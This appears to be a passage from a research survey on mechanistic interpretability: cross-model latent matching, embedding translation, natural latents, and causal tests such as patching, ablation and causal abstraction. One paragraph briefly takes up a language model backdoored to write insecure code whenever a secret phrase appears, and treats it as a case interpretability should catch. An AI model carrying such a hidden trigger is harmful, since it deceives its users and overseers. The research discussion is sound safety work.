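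However, their tree is only partly a global measure, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In any case, both studies concern which inputs a model treats as similar, whereas someone testing a candidate latent needs evidence about that latent.

### Matching latents across two language models

Peng and colleagues looked for such evidence in their two text-embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. They trained a separate autoencoder on each, correlated the latents' activations over about 89 million texts, and paired the latents one-to-one across the two models. With dictionaries of 131,072 latents, about 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had at least 0.5. Larger dictionaries gave more matches, but the share of latents matched generally fell.

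Two latents might each be either on or off, and active on 10 texts out of 1,000. Their correlation is about 0.7 if they share seven of those texts and about 0.5 if they share five. Two latents can therefore match at a threshold of 0.5 even when half of the texts that activate one don't activate the other.

Both latents in one pair, which has a correlation of 0.60, respond to telescopes. Nemotron's latent also responds to a text about the eyepiece of a compound microscope and another about building a spectrometer, but Gemini's does not, so Nemotron's seems to cover optical instruments more broadly. Both latents in another pair, which has a correlation of 0.65, respond to trade tariffs, but only Gemini's responds to "define autarky".

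Thousands of such matches are unlikely to be due to chance, since unrelated latents would have correlations very close to zero over so many texts. The models may share more features than the 8% match rate suggests, because some of the failures to match probably come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents in one autoencoder have no match in another trained on the same network. A fair comparison would be the match rate between two autoencoders for Gemini alone, with the same dictionary size and activation threshold.

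### One dictionary for several networks

Training a single dictionary on several networks removes the need to match latents afterwards. Thasarathan and colleagues did this with a universal sparse autoencoder for a small set of vision models. But the training encourages the latents to be shared, so finding shared latents is weak evidence that the networks share units.

*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models. To check each latent, it correlates the activations that two models produce on the same text, including positions where only one model activates the latent, because those are real disagreements. As a control, it takes separately trained autoencoders and pairs each latent with its best-correlated partner, allowing several latents to share a partner. This gives the control an advantage over any one-to-one matching, so if the shared dictionary still has higher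 correlations, matching separate dictionaries could not have achieved them.

Crosscoders, which the character-counting study used to analyse several layers at once, can also analyse several models. Each latent then has one strength shared across the models and a separate direction in each. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base language model with a version trained further for chat. Shared latents had consistently similar directions in the two models, as expected, because the chat model starts as a copy of the base model and inherits its coordinates. The comparison is useful for finding what chat training changed, but it provides little evidence about whether independently trained networks converge on the same units.

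Crosscoders can also exaggerate differences between models. Their sparsity penalty can remove a latent's direction for one model even though that model represents the concept, so the latent looks specific to the other model. Latents that seemed specific to one model tended to be active more often than shared ones, which earlier work had traced to a bias in the method.

### Translating between embedding spaces

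With a map between two spaces, a researcher could translate a direction from one to the other and test it there. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned such maps for text-embedding models without examples of the same text in both spaces. Their method, vec2vec, passes vectors from either model through a common space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Further terms penalize the translator if a vector changes when translated there and back, or if translation changes the similarities between vectors.

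They trained each translator on two separate sets of a million text passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors in the other space came from the same text.

Across 20 combinations of source and target model, this worked for 82–100% of texts. Six of those combinations don't test the method, because the original vector worked at least 99% of the time without translation. They involve three models built on BERT, which probably inherited similar coordinates from it. In the other 14, using untranslated vectors almost never identified the right text, while vec2vec succeeded 82–100% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models share more than a rough similarity score, since the translator could use only the shapes of the two clouds of vectors.

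The maps were less reliable on text unlike the training passages. On medical records, accuracy when translating from Granite to GTE fell from 95% to 8%, and from GTR to E5 it fell from 84% to 1%. Both are still far above the chance level of about 0.01%. The average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors hardly changed. For Granite to GTE, it went from 0.87 to 0.85. Cosine similarity is a poor measure here because vectors in some models all point in similar directions. A baseline that almost never found the right text when translating from Granite to GTE still had a similarity of 0.85.

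Jha and colleagues translate whole vectors with a nonlinear translator, so a direction in one space could become a curve in the other. To test a particular latent, a researcher could add its direction to many vectors, translate each vector with and without the addition, and check whether the translations all shift the same way. The researcher would then need to show that the average shift can be used to detect or change the same feature in the second model.

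### Universal dimensions in vision models

The largest comparison of individual units uses neither neurons nor autoencoders. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied 162 vision models with 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated a matrix S of similarities between all pairs of photographs and approximated it as

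S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, with one weight for every photograph. Because the photographs are the same for all models, the researchers could compare dimensions directly, without aligning the models' spaces.

The dimensions of every two models were paired one-to-one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected by shuffling the photographs. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model had a median score of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension scored well below what the method could recover.

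Human raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. The universal ones mostly grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food. Dimensions with a clear theme are therefore more likely to appear in other networks, at least in this collection. But each dimension is part of a model's similarity structure, so a universal dimension need not correspond to a single direction in the activation vectors.

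### When must a concept translate?

These experiments measure how often networks agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when agreement is unavoidable. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable Λ, and the two agents may use different ones. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

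- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. It can be measured in either of two separate regions, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

If Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Alice's variable is constant for each value of Bob's.

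Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee for every variable Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

The result tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the experiment. If every bias is equally likely in advance, seeing the first batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the second. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

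For networks, the theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that any single latent or linear direction contains it. Bob's variable could be spread over thousands of neurons, and Alice's could be a complicated function of all of them. The theorem also requires Bob's variable to explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, which a real network's activations may not do. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all.

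### Shared data, shared artefacts

The theorem also applies to quirks of a dataset. Wikipedia's citation style is recognisable from either half of an article, so any variable that fully explains the connection between the halves must determine the style. Two networks trained on Wikipedia could therefore share a latent for that style, as could two autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text.

A serious objection to the matches between Gemini and Nemotron is that they may come from the texts used to train the autoencoders rather than from anything the networks learned. Peng and colleagues trained both autoencoders on the same texts, which came from datasets that NVIDIA had used to fine-tune Nemotron. One matching pair responds to half-angle formulas in trigonometry, and most of its strongest examples contain the words "half-angle". Autoencoders can learn latents for repeated words even from networks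 with random weights, so such a pair might appear even if neither network had been trained. Another pair responds to sentences in English, German and Indonesian that explain what a term usually refers to. Repeated words are a less likely explanation for this pair, but its correlation is only 0.35.

Three controls would separate the possible causes. A researcher could repeat the matching on untrained copies of both networks. Any kind of match that still appears should not count as evidence of learning. Training the two autoencoders on different texts and comparing them on a third set would remove matches caused by quirks of the analyst's data. Training the networks themselves on different data is the most informative control, but it requires by far the most computation.

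Mahner and colleagues come closest to running all of these checks. Untrained networks scored near zero on universality. When the researchers replaced the photographs with ones of objects in cluttered scenes, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Shared training images were not enough to produce universal dimensions. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, average universality by task type ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. Object and scene recognition scored highest in that group.

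Their conclusion that training data does not explain universality is less well supported. They found no difference between six models trained on ImageNet-1K and six trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, but the two datasets overlap. In a separate comparison of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Four models are too few to be sure, but the gap suggests that networks need somewhat similar training data to develop common units.

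Brains provide another check because they learn very differently from artificial networks. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). The more universal half of each model's dimensions also predicted which of three pictures people would call the odd one out with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Macaques do not learn from ImageNet, so a quirk of that dataset is unlikely to explain the match. But people chose test photographs of familiar objects, which could favour dimensions that match human categories.

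### When a unit does not transfer

A failed match is much weaker evidence against a unit than a successful match is for it. The second network's autoencoder may have missed the unit or split it differently, or the unit may be of no use to that network. A language model trained without records of Othello games is unlikely to represent the board, but the absence of a board representation there casts no doubt on the one in a network trained on such records. If larger models learn more features, as Peng and colleagues propose, some units should appear only in the larger of two models.

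Units that don't appear in other networks can also be important to the network that has them. In the vision models, a dimension's universality had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much of the model's similarity structure it explained. On average, removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction as much as removing a universal one.

Someone who kept only universal units would discard the ones that make a network unusual. Suppose a developer trains a model to write insecure code whenever a secret phrase appears. Other models were not trained to respond to that phrase, so a unit that represents it as a trigger would fail every transfer test, even though a safety researcher would want to find it.

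## Does the network use the unit?

A unit that appears in only one network can still matter there, but only if something later in that network depends on it. A network can contain information that its later parts don't use. In each MLP block of GPT-2 small, a matrix maps the activity of 3,072 neurons to a vector of 768 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. The matrix must therefore map at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity to zero. A linear classifier might decode a feature perfectly from those dimensions, but changing the feature's value there would not affect the output.

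The weekday circle in GPT-2 may also go unused, at least for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues asked the model 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. It answered 8 correctly, where guessing would give 7. On similar questions about months, it answered 10 of 144 correctly, where guessing would give 12. GPT-2 may use its circles for something else, such as continuing a list of days. Engels and colleagues also cite Hanna and colleagues, who found that a language model arranged the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape that had no causal role.

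### Ablation, steering and patching

To test whether the network uses a unit, researchers change the unit's value while the network is running and see how the output changes. They do this in three main ways. Suppose d is a direction of length 1 and a is the activation vector.

To remove the unit, which is called ablation, the researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, subtracts the part of the vector that lies along d, and runs the later layers on the result. Since zero may be an unusual value for the unit, many researchers instead set it to its average over many inputs. If the network can no longer do a task, the unit was necessary for that task in that setting.

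A null result is harder to interpret. Suppose an output needs a signal of at least 1, and two units each supply a signal of 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. Backup components can also hide an effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence from McGrath and colleagues that components normally inactive on a task can take over when a researcher ablates another component.

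Steering adds the direction d to the activation vector a at a chosen strength α, giving a′ = a + αd. If adding a "French" direction makes a model write in French, the direction is sufficient to push the output toward French. But the network's activations may never vary along that direction on ordinary inputs, and a large α can produce activation vectors unlike any that the network normally computes.

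Activation patching uses values from a second input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and stores the activation of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the usual one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries enough information to change the answer. To patch only one direction, the researcher replaces the second activation vector b with

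b′ = b + (a · d − b · d)d

This replaces b's value along d with a's and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The network produced a's value, but the combination of that value with the rest of b may be new.

### Replacing only the weekday circle

A successful patch along one direction may still depend on other information in the vector. Engels and colleagues dealt with this by averaging out that other information. They used Mistral 7B, which answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B, which answered 29 and 143 correctly.

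They took the activation vectors at the token for the day and reduced them to their five largest principal components. They then trained a linear map from these components to a circle, with the seven days at equal angles. To intervene, they moved the point on the circle to the position of a different day and replaced everything else in that activation vector with its average over all the prompts. They did this for each of the six other days in every question, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

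A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. The measure of success was the original answer's logit minus the logit of the substituted day's answer, so a negative number means the model now favors the substituted day's answer.

In early layers, changing only the circle to represent another day had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a question about that day. The rest of the vector contained only averages, so the circle held nearly all the information the models needed about which day the question named. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

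Patching the circle also usually worked better than patching all five principal components. But this comparison is biased towards the circle, because the five-component patch left the rest of the original vector in place, and any other traces of the original day could have counteracted the patch.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions off the circle's edge, at distances from 0 to 2 and at 100 angles, to see how Mistral uses the circle. The results suggested to them that the angle encodes the day. This would fit either a circular unit or seven separate directions in the same plane. If a later layer compared the point with each of the seven directions and selected the best match, the answer would also depend only on the angle.

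Finding this plane a second way strengthened the evidence that it belongs to the network. The weekday plane was taken from a cluster of latents in layer 8 of Mistral, using an autoencoder trained on general text and not on these questions. A circle fitted inside that plane was then compared with one fitted directly to the layer 8 activations for the questions.

| Source of the circle | Effect at layer 8 | Effect at layer 6 |
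|---|---|---|
| Fitted directly at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Plane from layer 8 latents | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.32 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the new answer over the original. The directly fitted circle worked slightly better in its own layer but had no useful effect two layers earlier. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information that one layer writes and a much later layer reads should stay in roughly the same place in between. The plane from the latents met this expectation. However, this is one plane in one model, so it is weak evidence about how most latents would do.

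The baselines did not include a random plane. One drawn from all 4,096 of Mistral's dimensions would be easy to beat, because on average it would contain only 0.05% of the squared length of any given direction. A random plane within the same five principal components would be a much fairer comparison, since on average it would contain 40% of the squared length of any direction in that space.

### Dormant pathways

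Patching along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the network does not use that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every input.

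Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would produce the same output. The disconnected unit has different values for the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit, which affects the output.

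The same effect appears in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the right completion is the name that appears only once, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, do most of this task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 record the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them and contributes almost nothing.

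Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output. At 100% the lead is zero on average, and above that the wrong name is ahead.

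| Location | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that the output matrix sends to zero. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both checks, although its disconnected part is harder to define. For that part, Makelov and colleagues used the component that three of the name-picking heads do not read.

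They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the successful patch in the trained MLP isn't evidence that training created a unit there. They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network works. They point out that the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal, fails the same check. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

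This calculation depends on the remainder's length, which is less than 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as the original code does, removes the loss and makes the output 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. But the misleading direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine direction keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't separate the two directions in this network, because the network has a single output, only one hidden direction affects that output, and both remainders point that way. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the check may work better there.

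The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues, who got similar figures of 4% and 70%, interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that if the probability a model gives the right name dropped from 0.505 to 0.5025, its measured preference for that name could fall by 50% without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would reliably change the answer.

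They largely agree on the facts. The name's position is readable and usable in the residual stream after layer 8, and the MLP contributes little. The MLP direction can change the output, but the −8% for the whole MLP is strong evidence against GPT-2 using that direction on ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could in principle contain two useful signals that cancel out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the same cancellation would have to occur in one MLP block after another.

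### Matching any algorithm to any network

A more ambitious test is whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. In causal abstraction, the researcher looks for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such changes for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

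*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that unrestricted maps make this test trivial under five assumptions: the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of texts is; no two inputs give the same activations in any layer; for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it; the network's layers can follow the order of the algorithm's steps; and the network answers correctly.

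Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the answer the algorithm would give after the change, because the activations identify the input. It can then output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network's answers can therefore match the algorithm's perfectly even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm's variable as a separate unit.

The experiments on Pythia models used the same kind of name task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names were repeated. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched even models with random weights at 100% accuracy. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models (31 million and 70 million parameters), which never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

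Conclusions about where a variable is located depended just as much on the type of map. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the variable was harder to extract there. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. But the experiments measured accuracy on held-out examples, so good performance on new examples of the same kind doesn't rule this out. Philosophers had faced a similar problem, which was that a physical system could count as running any computation at all. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), many had presumed that stricter causal requirements would prevent this, and the new theorem is an even stronger triviality argument.

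Researchers can respond by limiting the maps in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, allows only linear maps that cannot enlarge a vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) discusses another condition, which assigns each variable its own block of the network's variables, because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a variable is. A restriction to linear maps suits the claim that a particular direction is a unit, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Researchers also still need a null model, since Makelov and colleagues used a linear method to find their strong direction in a random MLP.

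### Checking what later layers read

The causal evidence for a unit is much stronger when it identifies which components write to the unit and which read from it than when it shows only that patching the unit changes the output. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues calculated which change to the residual stream would most strongly shift the attention of the name-picking heads from one name to the other. This direction, calculated without patching, had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that distributed alignment search had found, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. They also confirmed that the heads that supply the position signal write to the direction found by the search.

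This check was possible only because earlier researchers had identified the heads that perform this small task. StefanHex suggests a test that might apply more widely. According to theoretical toy models, a network that computes with many overlapping features has to suppress the noise between them, so it may treat those features' directions differently from arbitrary ones. If so, small changes along a real unit's direction should affect later layers in a recognisable way. Some experiments suggest that autoencoder latents have unusual effects, but StefanHex leaves the comparison with theory to future work.

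### Training a dictionary on its effects

Ordinary autoencoders learn to rebuild activation vectors, whether or not the details they rebuild matter to the network. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the objective. They replaced the activation vector with the autoencoder's output, ran the rest of the frozen network, and trained the autoencoder to keep the final predictions close to the original ones. The loss was

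loss = KL(ŷ, y) + sparsity penalty

where y and ŷ are the network's predicted probabilities before and after the replacement, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A second version also penalised differences between the original and new activations in all later layers. These are the results for three autoencoders on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harmed its predictions by similar amounts:

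| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An ordinary autoencoder therefore needed about twice as many active latents to preserve the predictions, and much of what it represented did little to preserve them. The new autoencoders' latents were no harder to interpret, but the autoencoders took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

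Training autoencoders to preserve only the network's output brought back the problem of dormant pathways. Activations in later layers differed from the originals much more than they did with an ordinary autoencoder, so the network may have reached similar predictions by a different route. Two such autoencoders trained from different seeds also learned quite different latents. Autoencoders trained to preserve later activations as well were much more consistent across seeds, and they kept those activations almost as close to the originals as an ordinary autoencoder did. An effect on the output is therefore not enough to determine the units, and constraining how the network produces that output seems to help.

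Transcoders and the weight decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* are other attempts to describe a network's computation. Both still need causal tests, because a compact imitation of a computation can split it into different parts than the network does.

### Controls for a causal test

A causal test needs a comparison with other directions. The comparison for steering should use random vectors of the same length, preferably with the same covariance as the real activations, because a large change in almost any direction can disrupt a network. The comparison for ablation should also match how often the units are active, which is why Gerasimov and colleagues switched off more of the rare, unstable latents than of the stable ones.

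Random directions are too weak a baseline for a direction trained to change the output. If later layers were linear, patching along a random direction in a layer of 768 dimensions would have, on average, 1/768 of the effect of patching the whole layer. A fair control is to train a direction the same way in a place that cannot contain the unit, such as a block with random weights. Patching the whole component also helps, because if this has little effect, a unit that seems powerful inside the component may depend on a dormant pathway.

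Off-target effects show whether the intervention changed one thing or many. Changing the represented weekday from Monday to Friday should change the model's answer to a question about Monday, but it should not affect the duration in the question or the model's grammar. If only the intended effect were measured, a direction that replaces the whole question would also score well. Editing benchmarks include this check, but partly random dictionaries have also done well on them, which is a reason to report the scores for intended and off-target effects separately.

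Testing a direction on new inputs helps show whether it fits only the examples used to find it. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions for the name task on new names, objects and sentence templates. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt and would probably fail on any other fact.

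Where possible, the best way to check an intervention is to compare its result with the activations from an input that really has the changed feature. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) tested ways to change an object's colour inside a vision network by rendering the same object in the new colour and comparing the network's activations for that image with those produced by the intervention. The best operations came within 0.17–0.40% of the real activations, more than ten times closer than leaving the activations unchanged. Sun also found that a random operation could score higher than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure of similarity to the true colour change, yet completely destroy the network's later behaviour.
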